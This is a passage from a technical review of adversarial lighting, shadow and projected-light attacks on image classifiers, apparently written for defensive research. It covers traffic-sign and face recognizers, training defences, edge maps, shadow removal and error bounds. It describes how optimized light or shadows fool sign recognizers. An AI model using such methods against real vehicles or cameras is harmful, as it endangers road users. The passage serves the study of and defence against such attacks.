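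Much larger models may do better. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on German signs, classified about 98% of shaded signs correctly, compared with 23% for a small vision transformer. That test didn't include added light. Size alone is probably not enough, because the coloured triangle of light described earlier fooled four CLIP models most of the time, though they were tested on everyday objects and without fine-tuning.

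Standard defences did little against Hsiao's attack. Compressing the image, randomly resizing it or cleaning it with another network changed the attack's success rate by at most 6 percentage points in either direction, whereas retraining on the attack's images cut it to between 12% and 21%. MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained their networks to match written descriptions of each sign, such as its shape and colours, without training on any attacks. Accuracy under added light rose by 1 to 4 points on German signs and 1 to 13 points on US signs.

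I would be careful with this last set of numbers. For five of six standard defences, the 2026 paper lists the same change in shadow accuracy for Swin-T, to two decimals, as the 2025 paper lists for a different network, ViT-small. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the tables probably contains an error.

### Where plausible light ends

Hsiao's team argues that the effect of its attack can occur without an attacker, for example when a car misreads a stop sign because of reflections from its own headlights. The team's physical tests did not include headlights. At 50 metres, a headlight beam is much wider than a sign and lights all of it, so a circle inside the sign is a poor model of the beam, though it might represent a spot of glare on a shiny surface.

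Sunlight reflected from a window is a better match, but it rarely looks like the circles in the search. Like the shadow of a distant branch, a reflection from 50 metres away has a blurred edge. The blur is nearly half a metre wide, almost the width of a 60-centimetre sign. The reflection also moves about 20 centimetres a minute as the sun moves. A small, sharp spot needs a small mirror nearby, usually held by a person. A passing reflection may also do little harm to a car that remembers signs, and three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested remembered them.

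An attacker also aims the light, whereas an accidental reflection lands wherever the building and the sun put it. The relevant figure for accidents is therefore the failure rate under random spots of realistic size and blur, which can't be determined from the success rate of an attacker's search.

*RFLA* (2023) is a borderline case. It uses reflected sunlight, but particle swarm optimization sets the shape, colour and transparency of the patch, and someone has to shape and colour the light to give it sharp corners and the chosen tint.

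Lasers, projectors and infrared lamps are clearly tools of attack rather than natural changes of light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) uses a near-infrared display with a changeable pattern that cameras record but people can't see. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) combines several views of a sign to repair the image before recognition, and reports an average accuracy gain of 54.8% against infrared, laser, shadow and projector attacks. Such work matters for security, but a model's response to a laser line or an infrared pattern is very weak evidence of how it will perform under a low sun.

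## How often ordinary lighting causes the same failures

An attack proves that harmful lighting exists. It doesn't prove that a model will often meet such lighting when nobody is choosing it.

Suppose a classifier misreads each traffic sign under 1% of the possible lighting settings. Its accuracy is then 99% under random lighting and zero under the worst lighting for each sign. Someone who tries 50 random settings on one sign has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% chance of finding a harmful one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 tries.

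A classifier that failed on 1% of the signs in every light and never failed on the rest would also have an average accuracy of 99%, but its worst-case accuracy would be 99% too.

Real lighting conditions also persist and can recur at the same time each day, which random draws don't capture. If a camera above a shop door is in harmful light for 1% of the year, that is about 88 hours, which could be roughly half an hour every afternoon for six months. A test on a single morning would miss the problem, but a customer who always comes at four o'clock could encounter it every day during those months.

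### Random and optimized light under equal limits

For CelebA faces at ε = 0.4, random relighting leaves FaceNet's AUC at 0.9928, against 0.8952 for the attack, so random light does about 4% as much damage. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison at other limits and on the two recognizers that the search did not use. The table gives the fall in AUC from the unaltered photographs:

| ε | FaceNet, random | FaceNet, optimized | ArcFace, random | ArcFace, optimized | CosFace, random | CosFace, optimized |
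|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.107 | 0.019 | 0.113 |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.272 | 0.069 | 0.216 | 0.077 | 0.229 |

Doubling the limit from 0.4 to 0.8 makes random light about 12 times as harmful to FaceNet. So any estimate of how rare harmful light is depends heavily on the range of light it covers.

At the same limit ε, random light also tends to change less than the attack does. A coefficient drawn uniformly between −ε and ε typically moves by about 0.58ε (the root mean square), while the attack often pushes it to the limit. Random light at ε = 0.8, with typical changes of 0.46, is therefore closer in size to the attack at ε = 0.4, with changes of at most 0.40. In that comparison, random light does 45% as much damage as optimized light to FaceNet, 65% as much to ArcFace and 68% as much to CosFace. Much of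 the attack's advantage at equal limits seems to come from making bigger changes rather than from finding an unusual direction.

This comparison is rough because some random coefficients at ε = 0.8 move well beyond 0.4, and those draws may cause most of the harm. Zhang's team also says in one place that its random baseline uses the attack's shading ratio and in another that it uses the DPR network, so the two columns may not come from the same relighting method.

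### Why random draws miss the worst light

The number of lighting parameters matters too. Suppose the changes are small, so that their effects on the loss simply add up, and that the loss is equally sensitive to all $N$ parameters. If $g$ is that sensitivity, the worst setting pushes every parameter to its limit in the harmful direction, while in a random setting most of the effects cancel:

$$\text{worst} = N g \epsilon, \qquad \text{typical random} = g \epsilon \sqrt{N/3}, \qquad \frac{\text{worst}}{\text{typical random}} = \sqrt{3N}$$

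With three lighting parameters, the worst setting raises the loss 3 times as much as a typical random setting changes it, and with nine parameters, about 5 times as much. The share of random settings that raise the loss at least half as much as the worst one falls from about 7% with three parameters to 0.4% with nine and one or two in a million with 27.

The calculation is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results on rendered objects, where optimized light was more effective than random light. They tested 10,000 optimized lights, changing each of the 147 lighting coefficients by at most 0.1. About 27 of those coefficients account for most of the effect. With that many coefficients, even a very successful attack is weak evidence of how often harmful light occurs by chance. Harmful settings were harder to find in their three-parameter daylight model, but any that exist there should be much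 easier to reach by accident.

Other lighting attacks give a very different picture from the face attack:

| Model and type of light | Parameters | Loss, random light | Loss, optimized light | Random as share of optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, smooth light, ε = 0.4 | 9 | 0.004 AUC | 0.101 AUC | 4% |
| SPOC navigation, overall brightness | 1 | 23.2% of episodes | 60.4% of episodes | 38% |
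| OpenCLIP, three glows | 12 | 26 points | 51 points | 51% |
| Robot arm, coloured spotlight | 6 | 65.8 points | 81.2 points | 81% |

The share doesn't follow the number of parameters, because these changes of light are too large for the simple calculation to hold. When most random spotlights already make the robot fail, the worst one can't do much more damage. The shadow attack on traffic signs may be similar, since its search often needed fewer than a hundred queries.

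If a high share of lighting settings cause failures, that shows only that harmful settings are common within the limits someone chose, not that they are common in ordinary lighting. For example, a strong red spotlight on a robot's table is rare, no matter how many different red spotlights would cause a failure.

### Failures inside the training range

One common explanation for lighting failures is that the model never saw such light in training. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether failures remain when the training images cover the whole range of lighting evenly.

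They rendered 40 3D models in each of 11 categories, with about 1,000 random combinations of camera and light per model, for roughly half a million images. Each scene had one to four lamps, and 11 numbers described each lamp: three for its position, three for the point it faces, two for its size and three for its colour. They gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant, so a network couldn't learn shortcuts such as "blue background means aeroplane".

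After training, the team drew new scenes from the same ranges and kept those that the network labelled correctly. Starting from each of these scenes, the team ran CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that the three-glow attack also uses. Here the search rejected any setting outside the training range and stopped at the first wrong answer or after 15 rounds.

The table shows the results when the search changed only the light. The last column is a rough estimate of worst-case accuracy, calculated by multiplying accuracy on random scenes by the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the search.

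| Network | Correct on random scenes | Failure found from a correct scene | Correct before and after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 42% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 49% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 49% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 20% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 31% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 29% |

The lighting changes that caused failures were small, averaging 6.5% of the parameter range for ResNet-18. Moving the camera was even more effective, causing a failure in 71% of cases with an average move of only 1.8%.

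The anti-aliased network has the best average accuracy, but the shift-invariant network does clearly better once the search begins. Smaller differences in the table mean little because each failure rate comes from only 20 starting scenes, repeated ten times. Even if all 200 scenes were different, chance could change a failure rate by about 7 percentage points either way.

These results rule out missing training data in the simplest sense, because the training images evenly covered the range that contained every harmful light. But they don't measure how common harmful light is around a typical scene, because the team did not test random changes of the same size. If the search used its software's default settings with a single lamp, it could try up to 165 lightings per scene. If each lighting had an independent 0.33% chance of causing an error, 165 random tries would also find a failure 42%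 of the time. The true share of harmful lightings near a scene could be that low or many times higher.

The networks were also not very accurate even before the search. ResNet-18 gets a quarter of random scenes wrong, so many of its correct answers were probably close calls. Plain objects from odd angles are hard to recognize, and a network that is right 99% of the time might have far fewer failures close to the scenes it gets right. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) still give 42% as the main figure for light in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, the journal version of the work, and report that the findings extend to photographs. The 2021 test on photographs used a program that can change the viewpoint but not the light, so the 2021 evidence about light comes only from rendered scenes.

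The team reports no clear pattern in the camera and light settings that cause errors. If that is right, a user couldn't prevent the failures by avoiding one kind of light. However, the plots in the paper's main text show only camera settings, so the evidence is weaker for light than for viewpoint.

### How a nearly perfect score can hide a failure

Madan and colleagues also ran a much simpler experiment, in which the classifiers did score above 99%. They classified lists of 20, 100 or 500 numbers, which were all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other. A very basic program can separate these classes. Yet unless the training set was very large, nearly every search found a misclassified list whose numbers were all still in the correct range.

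For example, suppose a classifier averages 100 numbers and assigns the list to the second class if the average is above 5. Random lists from the first class have averages close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so accuracy on random tests is effectively 100%. But a list of 100 eights also belongs to the first class, and the classifier gets it wrong. A search can reach that list from any starting point by raising the numbers one after another.

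The search can therefore have a near-100% success rate even if the only errors are in one small region, as long as every search can reach it.

Such regions are hard to remove with more data. With 100 numbers instead of 20, the networks needed nearly 100 times as many training examples before they began to resist the search, and with 500 numbers even 10 million examples weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the failures to 100,000 ordinary examples made no difference.

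The team then took one network that did resist, with failures found from only 14% of starting points, and retrained it with one thing changed at a time. The rate was 8% with new training examples and 99% with new random starting weights. Networks with almost the same average accuracy can therefore have opposite worst-case results, and an ordinary test doesn't show which kind of network a user has.

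Outdoor lighting parameters don't vary independently. Suppose a model fails only when four of them are all in the most extreme tenth of their range. Independent random draws produce that combination once in 10,000 tries, but at sunset low, orange, weak light and long shadows occur together. Drawing each parameter independently can therefore make an everyday condition look extremely rare.

### Errors by day and by night

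Hsiao's team made a small measurement of natural lighting in their traffic sign experiments by recording each network's accuracy on bright and dark photographs before adding any spots of light. On German signs, both networks made slightly fewer mistakes on dark photographs than on bright ones. On US signs, their error rate rose from 0.1% on bright photographs to 0.8% on dark ones.

With 40 queries, the attack fooled the first network on nearly twice as large a share of the dark German photographs as of the bright ones, but the network made no more mistakes on the dark ones when it was not under attack.

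These error rates probably understate the problem at night. The team left out the darkest photographs, where mistakes are most likely. They also used pictures already cropped to the sign, so the error rates don't include signs that a car's camera would miss in the dark.

FaceNet's AUC on unaltered face photographs is 0.023 lower for VGGFace2 than for CelebA. This gap, which reflects ordinary variation, is about six times the drop from random relighting at ε = 0.4, but lighting is only one possible cause. VGGFace2 was built to cover large differences in pose and age, and either could account for most of the gap.

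### What a count of errors can't separate

Any comparison of error rates by time of day has the same problem. Less light changes several things in a photograph at once, and only some of those changes resemble the effects of a relighting attack.

Sensor noise is one problem in dim light. Light arrives as separate photons, and the count at a pixel that collects about 10,000 of them varies by about 100, or 1%, from one picture to the next. In light 100 times as dim, the pixel collects about 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise too.

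A camera can collect more photons by keeping the shutter open longer, but this blurs anything moving relative to the camera. An object that passes sideways at 50 km/h moves 1.4 centimetres in a thousandth of a second and 46 centimetres in a thirtieth. A network that misreads a blurred sign at dusk might read it correctly in the same light from a parked car.

Glare occurs when headlights or a low sun shine into a lens and some of the light scatters, adding a haze to the whole picture. If a sign's white background has a pixel value of 0.80 and its black digits have 0.05, the background is 16 times as bright as the digits. A haze of 0.20 raises them to 1.00 and 0.25, so the background is only 4 times as bright. Dimming the light on the sign would have left the ratio at 16. Training on smooth relighting, which only multiplies pixel values, might not help with this kind of error.

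Results from driver-assistance systems also depend on factors outside the camera image. Many systems combine the camera with radar, which can hide the camera's mistakes, and a test of automatic braking on a dark road also tests the car's headlights. Crash records also reflect the driver, the speed and the brakes.

Differences in traffic can even make a system's error rate change between day and night when light has no effect on it. Suppose a system misses 2% of pedestrians in towns and 10% on country roads, at any hour. If 90% of the pedestrians it encounters by day are in towns, it misses 2.8% of them. If only half of those it encounters at night are in towns, it misses 6%, more than twice the daytime rate.

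Face recognition has similar complications. People may arrive at a door in the evening wearing hats or scarves, and some security cameras switch to infrared after dark, which changes how skin and hair look even if the room is well lit. The result also depends on the lighting in the stored photograph, so a person who enrolled under office lamps may match well under those lamps at midnight but badly in the sun at noon.

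Paired photographs can separate many of these causes. A tester can photograph one sign through the day with a fixed camera, so that the sign, distance and viewing angle stay the same. The tester can then edit copies of the noon photograph to add darkness, noise, blur and haze one at a time. If the network fails at dusk but not on the darkened noon photograph, darkness alone isn't the cause.

The tester also needs enough independent lighting conditions. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For example, a hundred evenings without an error are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. A thousand video frames from the same evening still count as roughly one lighting condition.

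## Training a model against worst-case lighting

Adversarial training against light alternates between finding the most harmful light for the current model and training the model on images relit that way. The search has to start again after each change, because the changed model has different weaknesses. Robey and colleagues wrote the goal in 2020 as

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(G(x,\delta),\, y;\, w\big)\right]$$

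$w$ is the network's weights, and $x$, $y$ and $\ell$ are the image, its correct label and the loss, as before. $G$ relights the image using the lighting parameters δ, and Δ is the range of parameters allowed. The inner maximum is each image's loss under the worst lighting for that image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which are adjusted to lower the average of these losses across all the images. Robey's team meant the formula for natural changes of any kind, so $G$ can also add snow or fog.

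### One training step

For example, a single parameter might set the position of the lamp in a photograph of a sign, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). The current network might have a loss of 0.3 with the lamp on the left, 0.1 in the middle and 1.2 on the right. The program first holds the weights fixed, searches for the lamp position with the highest loss, which is on the right, and relights the photograph to match. Then it holds the light fixed and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on the relit photograph. Afterwards the loss might be 0.9 on the right and 0.4 on the left, so one step can slightly raise the loss under other lighting.

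In practice, each step processes a batch of images. Robey's team adds the loss on the unaltered photographs, multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that the network still trains on ordinary light.

The second half of the step holds the worst light fixed, even though it may move when the weights change. This is fine for a small step because, as long as one setting is clearly the worst, the maximum loss changes at the same rate as the loss at that setting.

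But the search has to find that setting. If it had stopped on the left, the training step would have improved the network in light that was already nearly harmless, and the loss on the right could have grown without anyone noticing.

### Three ways to choose the light

Robey's team compared three methods, which differ only in how they choose the relit images. In outline:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
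    relit = CHOOSE(x, y)
    total = loss(relit, y) + λ · loss(x, y)
    change the weights slightly to lower total

CHOOSE by gradient ascent:
    δ = 0
    k times: move δ in the direction that raises the loss,
             then bring it back inside Δ if it has left
    return G(x, δ)

CHOOSE the worst of k draws:
    draw k random settings from Δ
    return G(x, δ) for the draw with the highest loss

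CHOOSE all k draws:
    draw k random settings from Δ
    return G(x, δ) for every draw
```

The paper calls these model-based adversarial training, model-based robust training and model-based data augmentation. Only the first two search for worst-case lighting. The third is ordinary training with $k$ randomly relit copies of each image.

The pseudocode makes it possible to compare the amount of computation required. The table counts each forward or backward pass of one image through the classifier as one unit, and counts passes through the relighting program the same way.

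| Method | Classifier passes per image | With k = 10 | Relative to ordinary training | Relighting passes, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2k + 4 | 24 | 12 | 21 |
| Worst of k draws | k + 4 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| All k draws | 2k + 2 | 22 | 11 | 10 |

A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, so taking the worst of $k$ draws needs even less compute by comparison. Random draws also work with a relighting program that provides no gradients. If that program is a large diffusion model, the total compute will depend mostly on the last column.

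The most harmful of 10 randomly drawn lighting settings has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of being among the worst 5% of all settings, and the most harmful of 50 has a 92% chance. That may be close enough to the worst light when there are two or three parameters, but with many parameters, even settings in the worst 5% can be far less harmful than the single worst one.

### What the comparison measured

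Robey and colleagues trained networks with different values of $k$ on dim photographs of house numbers and tested them on bright ones. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network labelled correctly.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.9 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 79.9 | 76.3 |
| Worst of k draws | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
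| All k draws | 81.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 79.7 |

When $k$ is 1, the second and third methods are the same procedure, yet their scores differ by half a point, so a gap of that size means little. Choosing the worst of 20 draws gains 1.5 to 2 points over a single random draw but takes about six times as much computation. More steps of gradient ascent make the result worse. The team suggests that a longer ascent finds more challenging images, which seems to have lowered the scores here.

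In the paper's main results, the worst-of-$k$ method scores 70.9% on what looks like the same task, well below every figure in its row of the table above. The settings must have differed, so only comparisons within one table are safe.

A bigger problem is that the paper's text describes worst-of-$k$ as choosing the worst draw for each image, but its pseudocode sums the loss over the whole batch and keeps the draw with the highest total. This is a much weaker search. If the loss on one image varies across lights with a standard deviation of 1, the worst of 10 draws for that image will typically be about 1.5 above average. Picking the worst of 10 totals over a batch of 64 images shrinks the gain per image by a factor of √64 = 8, to about 0.2, so the network trains on something close to random light.

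The results fit this interpretation. In 16 comparisons that included all three methods, covering changes such as background colour, snow and brightness, the two methods based on random draws were always within 3 points of each other, while gradient ascent differed from them by up to 19 points.

The main comparison is between gradient ascent and random light. Robey's team concludes that random sampling gives more robustness than gradient ascent against almost all the changes it tried. Training on all $k$ random draws beat gradient ascent in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but it lost 5 and tied 1. Leaving out the tie, 15 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. On the four changes of brightness, each method won twice, including a clear win for gradient ascent on bright German signs after training on dark ones.

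### Retraining on random shadows

Zhong and colleagues wanted to train their sign recognizers on the worst shadow for every picture, but the search took too long. On the German signs, a successful attack needs 127 queries on average, and there are about 39,000 training photographs. One pass through the data would take about 5 million queries, and the network needs many passes. Each search would also take longer as training made the network harder to fool.

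The team therefore gave each training picture a fresh random shadow in every pass, with random corners and random darkness. Then it ran its usual attack on the retrained networks, with the shadow coefficient $k$ at 0.43. (This $k$ is the darkness of the shadow and has nothing to do with the number of draws.)

| Network | Accuracy without shadows | Images that resist the attack | Queries per successful attack |
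|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, retrained | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

Retraining lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. It stopped 40% of the previously successful attacks on US signs, but only 18% of those on German signs. The attack still works on 59% of the US signs and 74% of the German ones.

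Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the swarm search stops after five runs. Allowing 100 runs had added little against the original networks, but the search already fooled those so often that it had little room to improve. Now that it takes 850 queries to succeed, it could well find more failures if it ran for longer.

The obvious compromise is to draw ten random shadows per picture and train on the most harmful one. This would take about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with at least 60 times for a full search. Zhong's team didn't try this compromise, so we can't tell whether the remaining failures come from using random shadows or from the limits of a small network.

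### Retraining on added light

Hsiao's team retrained the networks on images that its attack produced, then attacked them on daytime photographs with 120 queries per picture. The attack's success rate fell from 65% to 18% and from 61% to 17% on the two networks for German signs, and from 82% to 21% and from 73% to 12% on the two for US signs.

These results look much better than those for random shadows, but the two attacks differ too much to credit the search for the improvement. A circle of light has three parameters and a triangle has six, and 120 queries is a small budget compared with five runs of a particle swarm. Hsiao's team also has no control model trained on randomly placed circles.

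The training and test images come from the same light generator, so the networks may have learned the particular look of its spots. A real mirror or flashlight would have been a good test, but the team reports physical results only for networks without the defence. It also doesn't report accuracy on ordinary photographs after retraining, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

Both teams used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the weak designs in the comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues. A defence that helps these networks a lot might therefore help a better network less.

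### Edge maps

People recognize a sign by its outline and symbols, which a shadow doesn't change. In 2022, Wang and colleagues built a defence that gave the network this information directly, by adding a fourth value, either black or white, to each pixel's red, green and blue values. It stopped most shadow attacks on German signs.

They tried two ways of computing it. The first is Canny edge detection, a 1986 method that marks pixels where brightness changes sharply. The second, adaptive thresholding, marks a pixel as white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the pixels around it. For example, a pixel with a lightness of 70 is white if its surroundings average 60. A shadow with $k = 0.43$ lowers these values to about 30 and 26, so the pixel stays white. The result can change only along the shadow's border, where a dark pixel has bright neighbours.

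The team trained on pictures with and without random shadows, and on rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table gives the percentage of German signs on which the attack failed at three levels of darkness. It includes results from the team's repetition of Zhong's retraining.

| Defence | k = 0.20 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9.5 | 33.3 |
| Random shadows | 15.9 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
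| Threshold maps | 73.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Edge maps | 75.4 | 78.0 | 85.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by about one percentage point, to 98%. The improvement is large, but the rotated and shifted copies may account for some of it, since Zhong's retraining didn't use them.

The attack only partly accounted for the new defence. Wang and Mayor's team reused Zhong's attack code without redesigning it, but that attack scores each shadow by querying the defended network, so the search does respond to the fourth value. An edge map has no useful gradient, and a gradient-based attack could fail for that reason alone. This problem, known as gradient masking, doesn't affect a trial-and-error search like Zhong's.

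The 2023 workshop version of the paper shows signs of this masking. Faint noise made with a single gradient step fails on 91% of pictures when the model uses edge maps and on 37% when it has no defence. Faint noise made with the much stronger Carlini-Wagner attack fails on only 20% with edge maps, 17% after training on random shadows alone, and 2% with no defence.

An attacker who knew about the edge maps could adapt the attack to them instead of rerunning the old code. Each side of a triangular shadow adds a straight line to the map, so the attacker could search for positions where these lines turn one digit into another. The attacker could also run the search more times or use shadows with more corners, which already made the attack stronger on undefended networks.

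When an attack succeeds, it takes about as many queries against a network that uses edge maps as against one retrained on random shadows. Wang's paper makes edge maps look harder to attack, listing 456 queries per successful attack with edge maps and 126 after retraining on random shadows. But nearly all the figures in its row for random shadows are those that Zhong and colleagues reported for the network with no defence. They reported 465 queries for the retrained network.

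Wang's team calls its method a starting point and says it isn't robust enough for critical uses such as reading signs. This is a fair judgement, since about a fifth of the signs are still open to attack.

*Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (2021), by Sun, Li, Xiao and colleagues, found that a network trained only on the edges in photographs resisted several kinds of attack better but was less accurate on ordinary images. Using a second network to redraw a picture from the edges recovered some of the lost accuracy.

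### Removing the shadow first

Another option is to repair the picture before it reaches the classifier. Cao and colleagues argue that this suits cars, whose makers don't let outsiders retrain the classifier. Their program, SafeSign, is trained on signs that another network has damaged with many patterns, so nobody has to know the attack in advance. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 54.8%, but its introduction reports a gain of "up to 54.8%", which is a weaker claim.

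Combining several views of a sign, as SafeSign does, helps most when each view is damaged differently. A shadow from a fixed object covers the same part of the sign in every view, so the program has to rely on what remains visible inside the shadow.

Cao's tests use four published attacks, including Zhong's shadows. A demanding test of any repair program would let the attacker score each candidate shadow after the repair, because the shadow that best fools the classifier alone may differ from the one that best fools the repair program and classifier together.

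Attackers can also target the repair network. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) attacks shadow-removal networks with noise. As the survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) explains, ordinary attack noise is hard to hide in dark regions, so this attack uses less noise inside the shadow and more outside it. Both works concern the quality of the repaired picture, so they don't show how often a sign recognizer that uses the picture would fail. The researchers who made the false lane markings suspected that shadow removal was turning bright stripes into lanes.

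### When the training should carry over

The traffic-sign teams built their defences to stop attacks, while Robey's team aimed to handle natural changes from the start. Simple reasoning shows when training against the worst light must help with natural light, whatever the purpose of the training.

We take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. We assume that every natural photograph matches a relit version $G(x,\delta)$ of some reference image $x$, and that the reference images resemble those used to measure the worst-case error. Natural light mostly falls inside Δ, and falls outside it with probability η.

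A natural photograph whose light is inside Δ can't have a higher loss than the worst setting in Δ. One whose light is outside can have any loss, but never more than 1, and this happens with probability η. Averaging over both cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{natural}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell\big(G(x,\delta),y\big)\right] + \eta$$

If the worst-case error is 10% and 5% of natural light falls outside the range, the natural error is at most 15%.

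Training carries over only if it lowers the error under natural changes of light, so the bound has to be compared with the error before training. A model that got 30% of evening photographs wrong before training must have improved by at least 15 points. If it got only 4% wrong, it could have improved or become worse and still be within the bound.

The bound doesn't apply directly to cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers train on, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A few confident mistakes outside Δ can therefore raise the average loss by more than η.

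### How each condition can fail

The relighting has to be accurate. A program that only makes smooth changes to the lighting can't reproduce the sharp edges of a lamp post's shadow, and one that only darkens pixels doesn't add the sensor noise of a real night photograph.

A relit image that is close to the correct one in pixel values may still make a network fail. Noise of about 3% of the pixel range can make an undefended network fail if an attacker chooses the noise, and relighting programs often make larger errors than that. Their errors are accidental and therefore usually less harmful, but this doesn't guarantee any limit on the harm.

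Using a relighting network learned from photographs adds another risk, because Robey and colleagues say there is no guarantee that its output will always match natural conditions. They saved such a network at eight stages of its training and used each version to train classifiers. The earliest version produced random noise and gave almost no protection, and later versions gave more.

η also has to be small, and nobody can calculate it without measuring natural light. Widening Δ lowers η but usually raises the worst-case error. For example, a narrow range might have a worst-case error of 10% and leave out 40% of natural light, for a bound of 50%. A wider range might give 35% + 5% = 40%. A range wide enough to leave out only 1% might include light so dim that no one could read the signs, with a worst-case error of 70% and a bound of 71%.

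The formula uses the true worst-case error. An attack finds only some of the failures, so its success rate may underestimate that error and make the bound look better than it is. The choice of test images also matters, because a network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones.

Finally, the natural photographs must differ from the reference images only in lighting. If people wear hats in the evening photographs, or the camera has moved to another street, the model may fail for reasons other than the change of light.

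### Why the bound is often useless

Zhong's retrained LISA-CNN shows how loose the bound can be. Its worst-case error is at least 59%, so the upper bound on its natural error is also at least 59%. Yet the network misreads only 0.44% of well-lit signs without added shadows, and its error under ordinary shadows is probably much closer to 0.44% than to 59%. For the German network, the bound is at least 74%.

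Edge maps reduce the error rate to about 22% plus η, and Hsiao's retrained networks reduce it to between 12% and 21% plus η. These would still be very high error rates for a sign recognizer in a car.

The looseness comes from the maximum, which counts a harmful setting in full however rarely a driver would meet it.

### Worst-case or random training

Training on random light has a bound of its own. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which natural light favours any setting inside Δ compared with random sampling. If relighting is accurate, then

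$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{natural}}] \;\le\; c\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{random}}] + \eta$$

Suppose a network has an error rate of 0.5% under random lighting. If no lighting setting is more than 10 times as common in nature as in the random draws, the network's error rate under natural lighting is at most 5% plus η. Its worst-case error rate could be 60%, so the bound from random lighting would be far tighter than the bound from worst-case lighting.

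The advantage disappears when some settings are much more common in natural light than in random samples. If a kind of sunset makes up 2% of natural photographs but only 0.01% of random draws, $c$ is at least 200, and the bound reaches 100%. The main strength of the worst-case bound is that it doesn't depend on how often each setting occurs.

Neither formula shows which kind of training works better, because each gives only an upper limit for one model. Suppose training on worst-case light produces a model with an 8% error rate in every light, while training on random light produces one with a 2% error rate in most light and 60% in a few difficult conditions. The second model makes fewer errors overall as long as those conditions make up less than about 10% of natural light, even though its worst-case error rate is more than seven times as high.

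A model can also be trained to balance average and worst-case performance, the subject of a chapter in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). For lighting, one such compromise would be to lower the loss that only the worst 5% of settings exceed, rather than the loss in the single worst setting. A rare reflection would then have little influence on the training, but a sunset that made up 10% of the training light would still count.

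## Whether the training helps under real indoor lighting

In 2020, Wong and Kolter tested which kind of training works better in real rooms. They trained some models on worst-case light, others on random light and others on real photographs taken under many lights, then tested them all on scenes the models hadn't seen. They used a collection of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights.

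### Learning a lighting set from photographs

Most of the attacks relight images with a formula or a renderer. Wong and Kolter instead trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, on pairs of photographs of the same scene under two lights. They drew the pairs at random because none of a scene's 25 photographs counts as the original.

The network has three parts. An encoder takes both photographs and estimates a mean and a spread for each of 256 numbers that describe the change of light between them. A prior network makes the same kind of estimate from the starting photograph alone. A decoder produces a relit picture from the starting photograph and one random draw of the 256 numbers.

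Training lowers the sum of two terms. One is the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the real second photograph. The other measures how far the encoder's estimate is from the prior network's. This second term tends to keep the useful numbers for each scene near the centre that the prior network predicts. Without it, the encoder could put them anywhere, and nobody could find them for a new scene with only one photograph.

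To relight a new photograph $x$, a program picks 256 numbers $u$, scales them by the prior network's spread $\sigma(x)$, adds its mean $\mu(x)$ and passes the result to the decoder $g$. The learned perturbation set is every picture this can produce when $u$ stays inside a ball of radius ε, the latent ball:

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\; x) \;:\; \lVert u \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}$$

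Adversarial training then works as usual, except that the search moves $u$ instead of a lamp.

Wong and Kolter encoded real pairs from scenes they had set aside and set ε to 17, the radius of the smallest ball that held all of them. Half of the real changes lie within 7.35 and three quarters within 8.81, so a few extreme pairs determine the full radius, which is nearly twice what would cover most real changes.

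### What the set must contain

Wong and Kolter's first condition for a perturbation set, that it contain a close copy of each real relit photograph $\tilde{x}$, can be written as

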